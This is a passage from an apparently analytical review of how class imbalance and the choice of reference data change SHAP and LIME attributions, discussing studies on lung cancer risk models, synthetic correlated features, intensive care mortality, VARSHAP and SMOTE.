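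Rank agreement is very sensitive to small changes. Suppose the eleventh feature moves up to first place and the others keep their order. Nine of the original ten features are still in the top ten, so the Jaccard index is 9/11, or 82%. But each of them has moved down one place, so the rank agreement is 0. Krishna and colleagues also propose pairwise rank agreement, the share of feature pairs that have the same order in both explanations. Over all 27 features, it would be 97% in this example, and the ordinary rank correlation would be 0.97.

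A low score should also be compared with the score expected by chance. Two random top-ten lists from 27 features share 3.7 features on average, which gives an expected Jaccard index of 23%. A shared feature has a one in ten chance of being in the same position in both lists, so the expected rank agreement is 2.3%.

The realistic chance levels are probably higher, because several of the 27 features, such as a history of thyroid cancer, are rare and presumably get attributions near zero for most patients. If the top ten only ever came from 15 features, two random lists would have a Jaccard index of 51% and a rank agreement of 5.1%. Near-ties among the minor features would also make the lower positions close to arbitrary.

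### Less agreement as cancer gets rarer

Both measures are relatively high when 40% of the training patients have cancer, and they fall as that share falls. This holds for both LIME and SHAP and for all three types of model. At the original prevalence, rank agreement with the balanced model is below 10% in every case, so on average fewer than two of the ten features in each list keep their position.

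XGBoost and the neural network also got worse at distinguishing patients with cancer from those without it. Their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with cancer above a random patient without it, started to drop when 5% of patients had cancer and fell further at the original prevalence. The random forest's AUC stayed high throughout, but its explanations also moved away from those of the balanced forest.

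Rai and colleagues then repeated the comparison for 100 test patients with cancer and 100 without. Agreement declined in both groups. For SHAP, rank agreement at the original prevalence was below 5% in each group, so on average less than one feature kept its position. They found no significant difference between the groups (all p > 0.01) and conclude that explanations deteriorate equally for both. This conclusion is a little strong, because failing to detect a difference doesn't establish that there is none. But the result still counts against the idea that explanations deteriorate more for the rare class.

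The lung cancer study reports that every imbalanced model differs significantly from the balanced one (p < 0.01, Wilcoxon signed-rank test). A balanced model compared with itself scores 100% for every patient, so the test apparently checks only whether the other models fall short of perfect agreement. Almost any retrained model would, which makes the result weak evidence about imbalance. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* cites the p-value as evidence that explanations became less consistent as the imbalance deepened, but the test compares each model only with the balanced one, so it doesn't test for that trend.

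The study has no second balanced model for comparison, although the database has enough patients without cancer to build 165 balanced training sets with no overlap among those patients. If two balanced models had a rank agreement of 30%, a score of 10% would be much less striking than it is against a baseline of 100%. The error bars don't address this because they cover variation among the 100 patients, not the effect of drawing a different 82 cancer patients for training.

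### Shrinking and reordering

Rai and colleagues compare XGBoost feature attributions for one patient with lung cancer. The LIME weight for the patient's age is 0.15 in the balanced model and 0.01 in the model trained at the original prevalence. The SHAP value of smoking falls from 0.16 to 0.05, but smoking only moves from second to third in rank.

The attributions have shrunk, but neither agreement measure can detect this. If all 27 attributions became ten times smaller, both measures would stay at 100%. Rank agreement counts smoking's move from second to third, but it would count a move from second to tenth the same way.

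A lower prevalence causes some shrinkage by itself, as the log-odds example showed. If the two models differed only in their intercept, a patient with a predicted probability of 0.90 in the balanced model would have one of about 0.05 in the imbalanced model. With a base value near 0.006, the attributions for all the features would then sum to about 0.045, which is less than smoking alone receives here. Unless the balanced prediction was well above 0.90, or other features had large negative attributions, the imbalanced model seems to have learned something different about this patient. That would not be surprising for an untuned XGBoost model trained on data that included 82 cancer patients.

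The ranking of features also changes. Diabetes without end-stage complications enters LIME's top five in the imbalanced model. It replaces chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, according to the journal's AI-assisted descriptions of the figures. The descriptions also show age lowering this patient's risk in the SHAP explanation of the imbalanced model, although LIME gives age a small positive weight. If the descriptions are right, two methods applied to the same model could give a clinician opposite accounts of how age affects the patient's risk.

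### Why the attributions should change, according to Rai and colleagues

The paper offers a theoretical account for each method. Its account for LIME concerns only the model being explained. According to the paper, a model trained on imbalanced data predicts values near 0 for most of the altered copies of a patient. The simple linear model fitted to those predictions then mostly describes the majority class, so its coefficients no longer show what drives a positive prediction.

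Small predictions better explain why LIME's coefficients shrink than why their order changes. LIME fits its linear model by least squares, so multiplying every prediction by 1/40 multiplies every coefficient by 1/40 and leaves their order the same. The order can change only if the predictions change by different proportions for different perturbed copies of the input.

For SHAP, Rai and colleagues start from the value function $v(S)$. They point out that balancing the training data changes both the model $f$ and the reference data. From this they conclude

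$$v_{\text{imbalanced}}(S)\neq v_{\text{balanced}}(S)\ \Rightarrow\ \phi_i^{\text{imbalanced}}\neq\phi_i^{\text{balanced}}$$

The implication doesn't hold in general. A SHAP value depends only on differences between values of $v$, so adding the same constant to $v(S)$ for every set $S$ changes no attribution. Two logistic models that differ only in their intercept and share their reference data therefore have the same SHAP values on the log-odds scale.

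The part about reference data applies only if each model's explanations use reference data with that model's own class shares. The paper's description of its methods doesn't specify the reference data. If every model had the same reference data, all the differences would come from the models and the explainers' noise. If each model's reference data were its own training set, the reference data would change smoking's attribution in the opposite direction from the model. Half of the patients in the balanced set have lung cancer, so it presumably contains more heavy smokers. A smoker stands out less against them, which would make smoking's attribution smaller in the balanced model. This could be another reason the SHAP value for smoking shrank only about threefold.

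### Age and smoking

The paper also compares partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To find the value of the curve at age 70, one sets everybody's age to 70, leaves their other features as they are and averages the predictions:

$$\mathrm{PD}(z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\bigl(z,\,x^{(i)}_{\text{other}}\bigr)$$

Rai and colleagues drew these curves for the balanced models and for the models trained at the original prevalence.

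| Model | Age, balanced | Age, original prevalence | Smoking, balanced | Smoking, original prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Rises steadily | Erratic | Rises, highest for current heavy smokers | Irregular, though current heavy smokers are still among the highest |
| Random forest | Rises, then levels off between 70 and 80 | Mostly rises, less distinctly | Higher for current and former smokers | Similar to balanced |
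| Neural network | Roughly a straight line | Roughly a straight line | Rises with intensity, current above former | Peaks at former heavy smokers |

This is the paper's best evidence that some of the models learned different relationships. Lowering a model's intercept flattens its curves on the probability scale, but if predicted risk rises with age for every person, it still rises afterwards, so the average curve can't become erratic. The difference in the curves' heights, however, comes mostly from the difference in prevalence. By the journal's descriptions, XGBoost's age curve peaks near 0.6 in the balanced model and slightly above 0.015 in the imbalanced one, and adjusting 0.6 for the lower prevalence gives roughly 0.009.

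*Do not explain without context* (2021) points out that partial dependence also needs reference data, because the curve is an average over some sample of people. Rai and colleagues write that they average over the training data. If they used each model's own training set, the two curves in a pair describe different groups of patients. That might change the height and steepness of the curves, but it seems unlikely to explain XGBoost's erratic age curve.

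The results also depended strongly on which of the three models was used. The random forest still produced plausible curves for both age and smoking with only 82 cancer patients, while the neural network kept its age curve but lost the expected pattern for smoking.

### Is the balanced model the right standard?

Rai and colleagues recommend balanced models as baselines for evaluating explanations. Stando, Cavus and Biecek (2023) made nearly the same comparison in *The Effect of Balancing Methods on Model Behavior in Imbalanced Classification Problems*, but used the model trained on the original data as the baseline. The choice of baseline affects which model is considered distorted. Across 21 public datasets, they found that balancing changed the models' partial dependence curves, and they warn that it can bias models towards a balanced distribution.

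Stando and colleagues handled one problem more carefully by computing all the curves on the same test data. They measured the difference between two curves as the standard deviation of the gap between them, so curves that differ only in height score 0. However, this measure still changes when a curve is stretched, and raising a low intercept stretches a logistic model's probability curve, as in the log-odds example. This may partly explain why every balancing method they tried significantly changed their logistic regressions on the real datasets.

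The balanced lung cancer model's probabilities are certainly wrong for the general population. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022) reports that balancing the data made logistic regression models strongly overestimate the probability of the rarer outcome without improving the AUC, and that the harm grew as the outcome became rarer. The paper warns that such estimates can lead to overtreatment. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) cites simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which several machine-learning algorithms produced the same kind of overestimates, which standard recalibration could not fully correct.

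The problem is easy to overlook because researchers who study class imbalance rarely check calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reports that none of 76 papers searched used a common calibration measure to evaluate a method.

Random undersampling discards majority cases, but a formula can map the resulting predictions back to the original prevalence. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* finds that this corrects the probabilities of undersampled tree ensembles. But *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) reports that the formula can give poor probabilities for some models, and that decision trees can be biased towards the minority class. Applying the formula before computing the attributions would at least have put the balanced and imbalanced lung cancer models on a similar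 scale.

Rai and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that undersampling inflates the estimated probabilities of cancer and may bias the reference model, and they suggest trying oversampling or matched patients instead. They also note that they used a single cohort, followed only to 2020, and had no independent dataset for validation.

The balanced model is the standard by convention, but one could still defend it as the better-informed model. Its age and smoking curves fit what epidemiologists know about lung cancer, and XGBoost's curves at the original prevalence don't. But it was also trained on about 80 times as many cancer patients. As in the credit experiments, the number of minority cases falls along with their share, and here the overlap with the balanced model's training data falls too. The model trained at 40% prevalence shared 80% of the balanced model's cancer patients,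 and the model trained at the original prevalence shared 1.2%. Agreement with the balanced model would probably decline down the table even if the class shares had no effect.

The database has enough data to separate these explanations. A developer who wanted to train at the real prevalence would have no reason to use only 82 cancer patients, because the database includes all 6,730 and the 1,112,055 others. By the rough variance formula from the credit example, the standard deviation is 6.4 times larger with the 82-patient set than with the balanced set, and 29% smaller with the full data than with the balanced set. A model trained on the full data would have the original imbalance and the same cancer patients as the balanced model. If its attributions on the log-odds scale, computed with the same reference data, largely matched the balanced model's, the shortage of cancer patients in the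 smaller sets would explain most of the disagreement that Rai and colleagues found.

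## Synthetic data: correlated features and known answers

In the credit and lung cancer experiments, the researchers could use only the minority cases in their datasets, and they could not know how much weight a feature such as debt or age should get. With synthetic data, researchers write the rule that produces the outcome, so they know how each feature affects it. They can also generate as many minority cases as they like and change one property of the data at a time.

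Changing only the class shares takes some care. In *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026) distinguish the class shares, the number of records per feature and how well the features separate the classes. Using genomic data, they vary the class shares and keep the other two fixed. But if their records-per-feature ratio counts both classes, as its name suggests, the number of minority cases still falls with the minority share. They also study classification errors rather than attributions.

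### Two features, six explainers

Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, generated datasets with two normally distributed features and a yes-or-no label. The label followed either a NOT rule, which depends only on the first feature, or an XOR rule, which requires both features for a perfect prediction. They combined each rule with four correlations between the features (0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1) and three levels of noise (0%, 25% or 50% of labels inverted). They then compared the importances from six explainers of tree-based models, including LIME and three versions of SHAP, with those implied by the rule.

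LIME and a similar surrogate method gave too much weight to the irrelevant feature, so Ayad and colleagues advise against using either on data with irrelevant features. For very noisy data, they also advise against Tree Interpreter, which splits a tree's prediction into an average and a contribution from each feature. They recommend the two faster versions of SHAP because all three versions gave much the same results.

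None of this advice concerns class imbalance, although the paper lists imbalance among the properties it evaluates. Two rules, four correlations and three noise levels account for all 24 synthetic datasets, so the researchers apparently didn't vary imbalance separately. They list two settings for the feature means, which might change the class shares, but don't report separate results for them. They describe three of their four real datasets as imbalanced, but those datasets also differ in size and features. The study therefore provides no evidence for or against an effect of imbalance on attributions.

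The known answers are also less certain than they seem. For NOT, Ayad and colleagues give the second feature a true importance equal to its correlation with the first, because it carries some of the same information. But the rule never uses the second feature, so SHAP with the independence shortcut, applied to the rule itself, would correctly give it zero. For XOR, the features can't predict the labels when half of the labels are inverted at random, but their formula still gives each feature an importance of 0.25, twice as much as at 25% noise.

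### Equally good models that use different features

Correlation matters because it can let models that predict about equally well rely on different features. In one of their results, under NOT with a correlation of 0.9 and no noise, a decision tree and a random forest both reach 100% accuracy. By the models' built-in importance scores, the tree relies entirely on the first feature, while the forest puts 39% of its weight on the second. The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many such models the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film about witnesses with conflicting accounts.

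The effect can also occur between two models of the same type. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proposes a mechanism for boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. If two features are nearly the same, a tiny numerical difference decides which one the first tree uses. That tree removes part of the signal the features share, and what remains slightly favours the feature already chosen, so later trees keep choosing it.

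If so, making a single model larger should not help. At a correlation of 0.9, a model with about 15,000 trees scored 0.938 for stability, compared with 0.958 for an ordinary tuned model. Averaging the SHAP values of independently trained models raised the score to 0.977.

### Why no ranking suits every model

*The Attribution Impossibility*, by the same three researchers, builds a theorem on the Rashomon effect. It concerns rankings of features by their overall importance in a model, such as their average absolute SHAP value over many cases. The theorem says that when retrained models order correlated features differently, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

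- **Faithful:** a feature with a larger attribution in the model ranks higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- **Complete:** the ranking has no ties.

The proof starts with two models, one that relies more on feature A and another that relies more on feature B. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, say A. If the ranking is also stable, it puts A first for both models, so it isn't faithful to the second, which relies more on B.

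This nearly restates the assumption that the models disagree. The paper's argument for why they would disagree is more informative. Suppose A and B are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their columns leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Then for any model that relies more on A, there is an equally accurate one that relies more on B. If the training procedure favors neither feature, each ranking of the two has probability 1/2, and two independently trained models disagree with probability 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2.

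The paper lists zero correlation as a way to escape the theorem, but the swapping argument doesn't depend on correlation. If two uncorrelated features have equal effects, chance differences in a finite sample still decide which one gets the larger attribution. Correlation makes those chance differences larger. In a linear regression with $n$ records and a correlation of $\rho$ between two features, the variance of the difference between their coefficients is proportional to

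$$\frac{1}{n(1-\rho)}$$

At a correlation of 0.8, telling the two features apart therefore takes five times as much data as it would if they were uncorrelated.

For features that are not equally important, the paper gives an approximate formula. Let $\Delta$ be the average gap between their attributions and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that gap across models. The share of models that put the less important feature first is about

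$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 50% when there is no gap, 16% when the gap is one standard deviation and 2% when it is two.

### From 1:1 to 1:20

An appendix to *The Attribution Impossibility* tests class imbalance on ten synthetic features in two groups of five. Features in the same group have a correlation of 0.8. The researchers trained 30 models at each of five class ratios and compared how the models ranked the two features in each of the 20 within-group pairs.

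The flip rate of a pair is the share of all pairings of two models in which the models rank the two features in opposite orders. If $k$ of the 30 models put feature A first, it is

$$\frac{k(30-k)}{435}$$

because 30 models make 435 pairings. The rate can't exceed 0.517, which it reaches when the models split evenly. The last column below is calculated from this formula.

| Class ratio | Unstable pairs | Highest flip rate | How the models split on that pair |
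|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 7 of 20 | 0.480 | 19 to 11 |
| 1:3 | 19 of 20 | 0.517 | 15 to 15 |
| 1:5 | 20 of 20 | 0.517 | 15 to 15 |
| 1:10 | 20 of 20 | 0.517 | 15 to 15 |
| 1:20 | 20 of 20 | 0.517 | 15 to 15 |

The paper's explanation is that a small minority class constrains the models less, so more of them can predict well while relying on different features.

The number of unstable pairs rises sharply, but the highest flip rate barely changes because it was already near its maximum in the balanced data. If every pair were a coin toss, each would have about a one in seven chance of splitting exactly 15 to 15, so at least one of the 20 pairs would probably split that way.

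The appendix doesn't give the threshold used to count unstable pairs. Elsewhere the paper calls a pair unstable if its flip rate is above 10%. By the formula above, a pair would pass that threshold if two of the 30 models disagreed with the rest. (The paper sometimes defines the flip rate as the share of models in the minority, in which case it would take four.) A pair that goes from one disagreeing model to four therefore counts the same as a pair that goes from one to fifteen. The table shows that more pairs passed the threshold, but not how unstable a typical pair became.

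The appendix doesn't give the number of records either, but the paper's other main synthetic experiments use 2,000. If this one did too, the minority class had 1,000 cases at 1:1, 500 at 1:3 and 95 at 1:20. In that case, the experiment again doesn't separate the effect of the minority class being a small share of the data from the effect of having few minority cases, which would have been easy to do with synthetic data.

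Even a shortage of cases doesn't fully explain the jump from 7 to 19 pairs. The rough variance formula from the credit example shows that going from 1,000 cases in each class to 500 and 1,500 raises the standard deviation by only about 15%. That would push 12 more pairs over the threshold only if nearly all of them were already close to it. The appendix reports one set of 30 models per ratio, so part of the jump could come from an unusual draw of the balanced data.

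Another experiment in the paper suggests that losing information can have the same effect even when neither class becomes rarer. With a correlation of 0.9, deleting 10% of the values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 of 20 to all 20, and the highest flip rate was again 0.517. The paper attributes this to a smaller effective sample.

Some of the flips may come from differences in the test cases rather than in the models. In the paper's experiments, each model generally gets its own split into training and test data, so the rankings are based on SHAP values from different test cases. On a breast cancer dataset, giving all the models the same split lowered the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102 out of 435.

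### When a tie is the right answer

The theory assumes that the five features in a group have equal effects, though the appendix doesn't confirm this for the experiment. If they do, neither order of a pair is correct, and an even split among the models reflects the truth better than agreement does. The surprising result would then be that, with balanced data, at most three models disagreed with the majority on each of 13 pairs. The models may have agreed because they all learned from the same generated dataset, in which some features happened to look slightly better than others. If so, the ranking that disappeared with imbalanced data was accidental.

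The paper's remedy is to average SHAP values over many models and report near-equal features as tied. In a simulated lending system with five correlated income features, 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants got a different main reason for refusal depending on which of 25 models produced it. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which would not have changed a notice that gave "income" as the reason. Averaging made the main reason the same every time, with income features tied in 12.3% of cases.

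Averaging can take many models, however. For the breast cancer dataset's least stable pair, averages over 25 models still flipped 30% of the time.

### What about features that are not near-twins?

The paper doesn't report results from the imbalance experiment for the 25 pairs with one feature from each group. In its main synthetic experiment, with a correlation of 0.9, such pairs flipped less than 2% of the time, compared with 48% for pairs within a group. But that experiment didn't vary the class ratio.

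The formula for unequal features gives a rough prediction. Suppose all the noise comes from having few minority cases, and their number falls to a tenth. The noise then grows by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. If the gap between two features was originally two standard deviations, the share of models that rank them in the wrong order rises from 2% to 26%. If the gap was six, it rises from almost zero to 3%. Features of similar importance would become harder to rank even if they were uncorrelated, while clearly different features would mostly keep their order.

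This makes it hard to accept the appendix's broadest claim, that instability is "essentially universal" in healthcare and fraud detection, where imbalance is standard. The experiment behind the claim uses only correlated features, probably with similar effects. In another of the paper's tests, correlated features with unequal effects never flipped, even at a correlation of 0.95.

The paper's results on real data don't support the claim that healthcare is worse than the rest either. Its survey counts a dataset as unstable if at least one correlated pair of features flips in more than 10% of models. Of the 77 public datasets surveyed, 52 (68%) are unstable, as are six of the nine in a separate healthcare group. Two of those nine aren't about healthcare but about software defects and the biodegradability of chemicals. The true figures may be higher in both groups, because with 20 models per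 dataset the survey would miss about two thirds of the pairs right at the threshold.

Only 12 of the 34 datasets with fewer than 20 features are unstable, compared with 40 of the 43 with 20 or more, perhaps simply because more features make more pairs that could flip. The survey doesn't break down its results by class ratio, so they don't directly test the claim about imbalance.

The paper's financial case studies all cover lending, not fraud. One uses a Lending Club dataset of 32,581 loans, in which three pairs of features have correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, and none of the pairs is unstable. Age and length of credit history have the highest correlation, but age contributes about three times as much to the predictions, so the models consistently rank it higher.

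## The same model explained with different reference data

In the debt example, changing the reference data changed an applicant's attribution even though the model and her score stayed the same. If the model has a second feature, changing the reference data can also reverse how her two features rank by attribution.

### One applicant, three comparisons

Suppose the second feature is the length of the loan, and the risk score is

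$$f(x)=-2+0.05\times\text{debt}+0.02\times\text{months}$$

where debt is a percentage of income. The applicant has debts of 40% and wants a 48-month loan, so her score is 0.96. Borrowers who repaid had average debts of 30% and an average loan length of 36 months. For borrowers who defaulted, the averages are 45% and 38 months.

| Reference data | Mean debt | Mean months | Base value | SHAP value of debt | SHAP value of loan length |
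|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All borrowers (6% defaulted) | 30.9% | 36.12 | 0.267 | +0.455 | +0.238 |
| Half repaid, half defaulted | 37.5% | 37 | 0.615 | +0.125 | +0.220 |
| Repaid only | 30% | 36 | 0.220 | +0.500 | +0.240 |

Each row adds up to 0.96. When she is compared with all borrowers, her debts matter about twice as much as the length of her loan, but when she is compared with the half-and-half sample, loan length matters more. Defaulters have much higher debts than other borrowers but only slightly longer loans, so adding defaulters to the reference data makes her debts look more ordinary and hardly changes how her loan length compares.

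The half-and-half values lie exactly midway between those for repaid loans and those for defaults only (−0.25 and +0.20). This isn't special to linear models. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that one can compute SHAP values against each reference case separately and then average them. If defaulters make up a share $r$ of the reference data, it follows that

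$$\phi_i(r)=(1-r)\,\phi_i^{\text{repaid}}+r\,\phi_i^{\text{default}}$$

This holds when SHAP fills in the unknown features from random reference cases, as in the formula at the start. In the example, the two features swap places once defaulters exceed about 37% of the reference data, and above 67% her debts count in her favour.

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives an even simpler example, a model that adds up its four inputs, here 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the reference data are all zeros, the SHAP values equal the inputs. The paper then uses 100 reference cases with random values between 0 and 10, which average about 5. By the linear formula, the SHAP values become roughly −4, −3, −2 and −1, so the input of 4 goes from having the largest attribution in magnitude to having the smallest.

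### The proposal to balance the reference data

In *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022) proposed balancing the two classes in both the reference data and the cases explained, whereas earlier studies had balanced only one. They reasoned that if few patients in the reference data died, the base value is low, so SHAP probably overestimates the values for patients who did die. "Overestimates" seems the wrong word, because these patients do differ more from the average patient than from a sample in which half died.

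The researchers' data cover 44,918 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, of whom 8.8% died there. A neural network predicted death from 21 measurements, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, with an AUC of 0.827. In training, the researchers weighted deaths so heavily that deaths and survivals counted about equally. They then compared reference data in which 8.8% or 50% of patients had died, without changing the network. The demonstration of their software library, nliulab's *BalanceSHAP*, uses 1,000 reference patients.

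With each reference sample, the researchers explained the model's predictions for either 8,982 patients at the original death rate or a balanced set of 1,579. The balanced set included every patient who died and a similar number of survivors drawn from three clusters. They computed the attributions with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation method for neural networks.

Liu and colleagues judged the explanations partly by eye. They plotted every patient's SHAP value for each feature and marked 14 "abnormal points" that went against the general trend, such as an older patient whose age appeared to lower the risk of death. With balanced reference data, 11 of the 14 followed the trend. Two more did so when they also balanced the set of patients being explained. The last point belonged to a patient with very high chloride, whom they consider a true outlier.

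Balancing the set of patients being explained can't have corrected those two points. SHAP computes a patient's values from the model, that patient's data and the reference data, so the other patients in the plot don't affect them. The balanced set leaves out about nine in ten survivors, so if the two patients survived, they were probably missing from the balanced plot.

It also isn't clear that the other 11 points were errors. If a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, changing the reference data shifts all patients' attributions for a feature by the same amount, so an abnormal point stays just as far from the others. It can move closer to them only if the model combines features, for example by treating age differently when kidney function is poor, or if Deep SHAP's approximation was inaccurate. If the model does combine features, the abnormal point may have correctly shown how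 it treats an unusual patient.

In their other test, the researchers ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value and trained new networks on only the top few. If balancing improves the ranking, these networks should predict better.

| Features used | AUC, original ranking | AUC, balanced ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 0.733 | 0.747 |
| Top 4 | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Top 5 | 0.772 | 0.775 |
| Top 7 | 0.793 | 0.800 |
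| Top 10 | 0.811 | 0.814 |
| Top 15 | 0.829 | 0.829 |

The gains were small. The largest was 0.014, about the same as the margin of error on the full network's AUC, although a paired comparison on the same patients could be more precise. Performance also did not improve steadily as the share of deaths in the reference data rose. With four or five features, rankings based on shares of 20%, 30% or 40% did no better than the original ranking.

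There is still a reason to expect some gain. Suppose a feature has weight $w$ in a linear model and its mean differs by $\delta$ between patients who died and patients who survived, with little variation within each group. If the share of deaths is $r$ in the reference data and $q$ among the patients explained, the feature's average absolute SHAP value is

$$w\delta\,\bigl[(1-q)\,r+q\,(1-r)\bigr]$$

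With 8.8% deaths in both, this is $0.16\,w\delta$. With a balanced reference, it is $0.5\,w\delta$, whatever $q$ is. Balancing the reference data therefore favours features that separate the two groups over features that vary mostly within them. This should help when choosing a short list of predictors for new models, although a better short list isn't necessarily a more accurate account of the original model. The formula also fits the study's finding that, with the same reference data, balancing the patients explained made little difference to the AUC.

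The researchers explained the model's predictions for 8,982 patients. The paper describes these patients as the validation set, which should be a tenth of the data, but 8,982 is a fifth, the stated size of the test set. If they were the test patients, the researchers ranked the features on the same patients they used to compare the rankings, which could affect the comparison.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they explained only one network and did not account for uncertainty in the importance of its features. They also acknowledge using only structured health data and only two kinds of evaluation.

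### Has anyone confirmed it?

Ihalapathirana and colleagues cite the proposal and report that SHAP values for their diabetes patients also varied less after balancing with SMOTE. But they also used their training data as the reference data, so their result doesn't test the proposal on a fixed model.

Any test of the proposal also has to allow for differences between random reference samples. Hwang and colleagues explained a fixed neural network for the GMSC credit data five times, each time with 100 reference rows from the same population. An applicant's leading feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs. On their two small datasets, the leading feature stayed the same about 96–97% of the time. Liu and colleagues report no repeated draws of their reference samples, so some of the changes they attribute to balancing could be due to chance, although their 1,000 rows would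 give much less noise than 100.

Other researchers find that the choice of reference data matters little. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) found only small differences between filling in zeros and filling in averages, but calls the topic "still under-explored". *RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice has a negligible effect as long as the reference data and the training data have similar distributions. A balanced reference deliberately departs from the original distribution, so the *RelShap* argument gives little reason to think that balancing has a negligible effect.

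### When a distant group changes

Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, consider SHAP's dependence on the whole dataset a flaw. They invented three groups of patients, with 1,000 in group A and 5,000 each in groups B and C. Two measurements, $X_1$ and $X_2$, determine a patient's outcome. In one dataset, everyone follows the same rule:

$$Y=X_1+0.2\,X_2$$

In the other, groups A and B keep this rule, but group C follows a different one:

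$$Y=X_1-0.05\,X_1X_2$$

The researchers explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A, where both measurements are 0. In the first dataset, SHAP gave both features positive values, with the larger for $X_1$. In the second, the value for $X_1$ rose and the value for $X_2$ became negative, although nothing had changed for patients in group A. LIME and the researchers' own method, VARSHAP, gave more consistent explanations.

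They ran this comparison in two ways. In one, they trained a separate neural network on each dataset, so the networks could also differ slightly near the patient. In the other, they used the known rules themselves as the models. These rules are identical around the patient. SHAP's values still changed in much the same way, which rules out retraining as the main cause.

In both versions, however, the known function also changes for group C, so the whole model is not fixed. The experiment is nearly the reverse of the loan example, where the model stayed the same and the comparison group changed. Here, the model's predictions change for part of the comparison group.

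The mechanism is the same in both. The patient's prediction is 0 under either rule, so the two SHAP values must add up to the negative of the average prediction over the reference data. If the reference data have the same mix as the training data, group C makes up 45% of them, so changing the predictions for group C changes that average.

VARSHAP alters the case at random, using a normal distribution centred on it, and measures the variance of the prediction instead of comparing the prediction with an average. A feature's attribution is the drop in this variance when the feature is held at its true value, averaged over sets of other features with the same weights as in SHAP. Giving SHAP a local reference sample would work less well because, as *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) points out, SHAP values computed against a sample centred on the case are nonzero only if the function is strongly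 nonlinear or symmetric around the case. For a linear model, every attribution would be zero, since the reference mean would equal the applicant's own values.

VARSHAP is not fully local either, because the spread of the random changes is proportional to each feature's spread in the training data. For a linear model, the size of feature $j$'s attribution is

$$\alpha\,w_j^2\,\hat\sigma_j^2$$

where $\hat\sigma_j$ is the feature's standard deviation in the training data and $\alpha$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. If the bank added a distant group of borrowers that doubled the standard deviation of debt, the attribution of debt would quadruple for everyone. The case study changes the rule for group C rather than its measurements, so it doesn't test this.

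LIME's consistency does not make it accurate. In a second case study, the outcome was $|X_1+X_2|$ and a third feature had no effect. LIME gave the third feature a substantial share of the attribution, while SHAP and VARSHAP gave it almost none.

Gajewski and colleagues also compared the methods on three real datasets, where VARSHAP ranked slightly ahead of SHAP overall. But tests of faithfulness also have to replace features, and the choice of replacement affected the result. On one such test, SHAP with sampled reference data had the best average rank of eight methods and settings when the test filled in random values, and the worst when it filled in a constant "black" value.

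### Compared with whom?

The argument for varying the reference data is that a contribution is measured from a starting point. The statement that debt added 0.455 to a score makes sense only if the reader knows what it was added to. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) therefore argues that users should choose reference data that fits the comparison they want to make. *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (2021) explains a single transaction twice, once against normal transactions and once against fraudulent ones, to give analysts contrasting explanations. On this view, all three rows of the loan table are correct, and a refused applicant who wants to know how she differs from people who repay should use the third.

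The case for local explanations is also strong. Suppose a bank changes how its model scores farm loans, but the scores of all car loan applicants stay the same. If a car buyer's explanation changes, she can't learn anything new from the change about how the model treats people like her. Gajewski and colleagues cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) that two piecewise linear models can behave identically around a case and still receive arbitrarily different SHAP values.

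But a local method's attributions depend on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses, much as SHAP values depend on the reference data. The predictions of a tree ensemble are flat between splits, so in a small enough neighbourhood no feature affects the prediction. A local explanation can also leave out what an applicant wants to know. For the linear loan model, VARSHAP gives the same attributions to someone with debts of 5% and someone with debts of 90%, and the attributions don't show whether the debts raised or lowered the score.

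SHAP's dependence on data far from the user's case is therefore a flaw if she wants to know how the model responds to small changes in her case, but it is unavoidable if she wants to know why her score is higher than other people's.

Balancing the reference data changes the population each case is compared with. SHAP then compares a patient with the average over a population in which half die, rather than with the hospital's average patient. For high-risk cases, this shrinks the attributions of the features that best separate the classes. In the loan example, the attribution of debt falls by 73% and that of loan length by 7%. For low-risk cases, balancing enlarges them. An applicant with debts of 25% has a debt attribution of −0.295 against all borrowers and −0.625 against the half-and-half sample. A clinician who wants to know why a patient's risk is above the hospital average should keep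 the original death rate in the reference data, however rare deaths are.

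## Oversampling and rare events: small changes to a single case

A lender can balance the training data instead of the reference data. The lung cancer study did this by discarding common cases, while SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) adds artificial rare ones. A lender that uses SMOTE may want to know whether an applicant's explanation would stay much the same if her details contained a small error, such as a rounded income.

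### How SMOTE makes a new case

SMOTE picks a minority case $x_i$ and finds its nearest neighbours among the other minority cases, usually five. It then picks one neighbour $x_{nn}$ at random and places a new case on the line between the two:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_{nn}-x_i)$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose one defaulter has debts of 50% of income and a 24-month loan, another has debts of 60% and a 48-month loan, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. The synthetic defaulter then has debts of 52.5% and a 30-month loan. SMOTE repeats this until the minority class is large enough.

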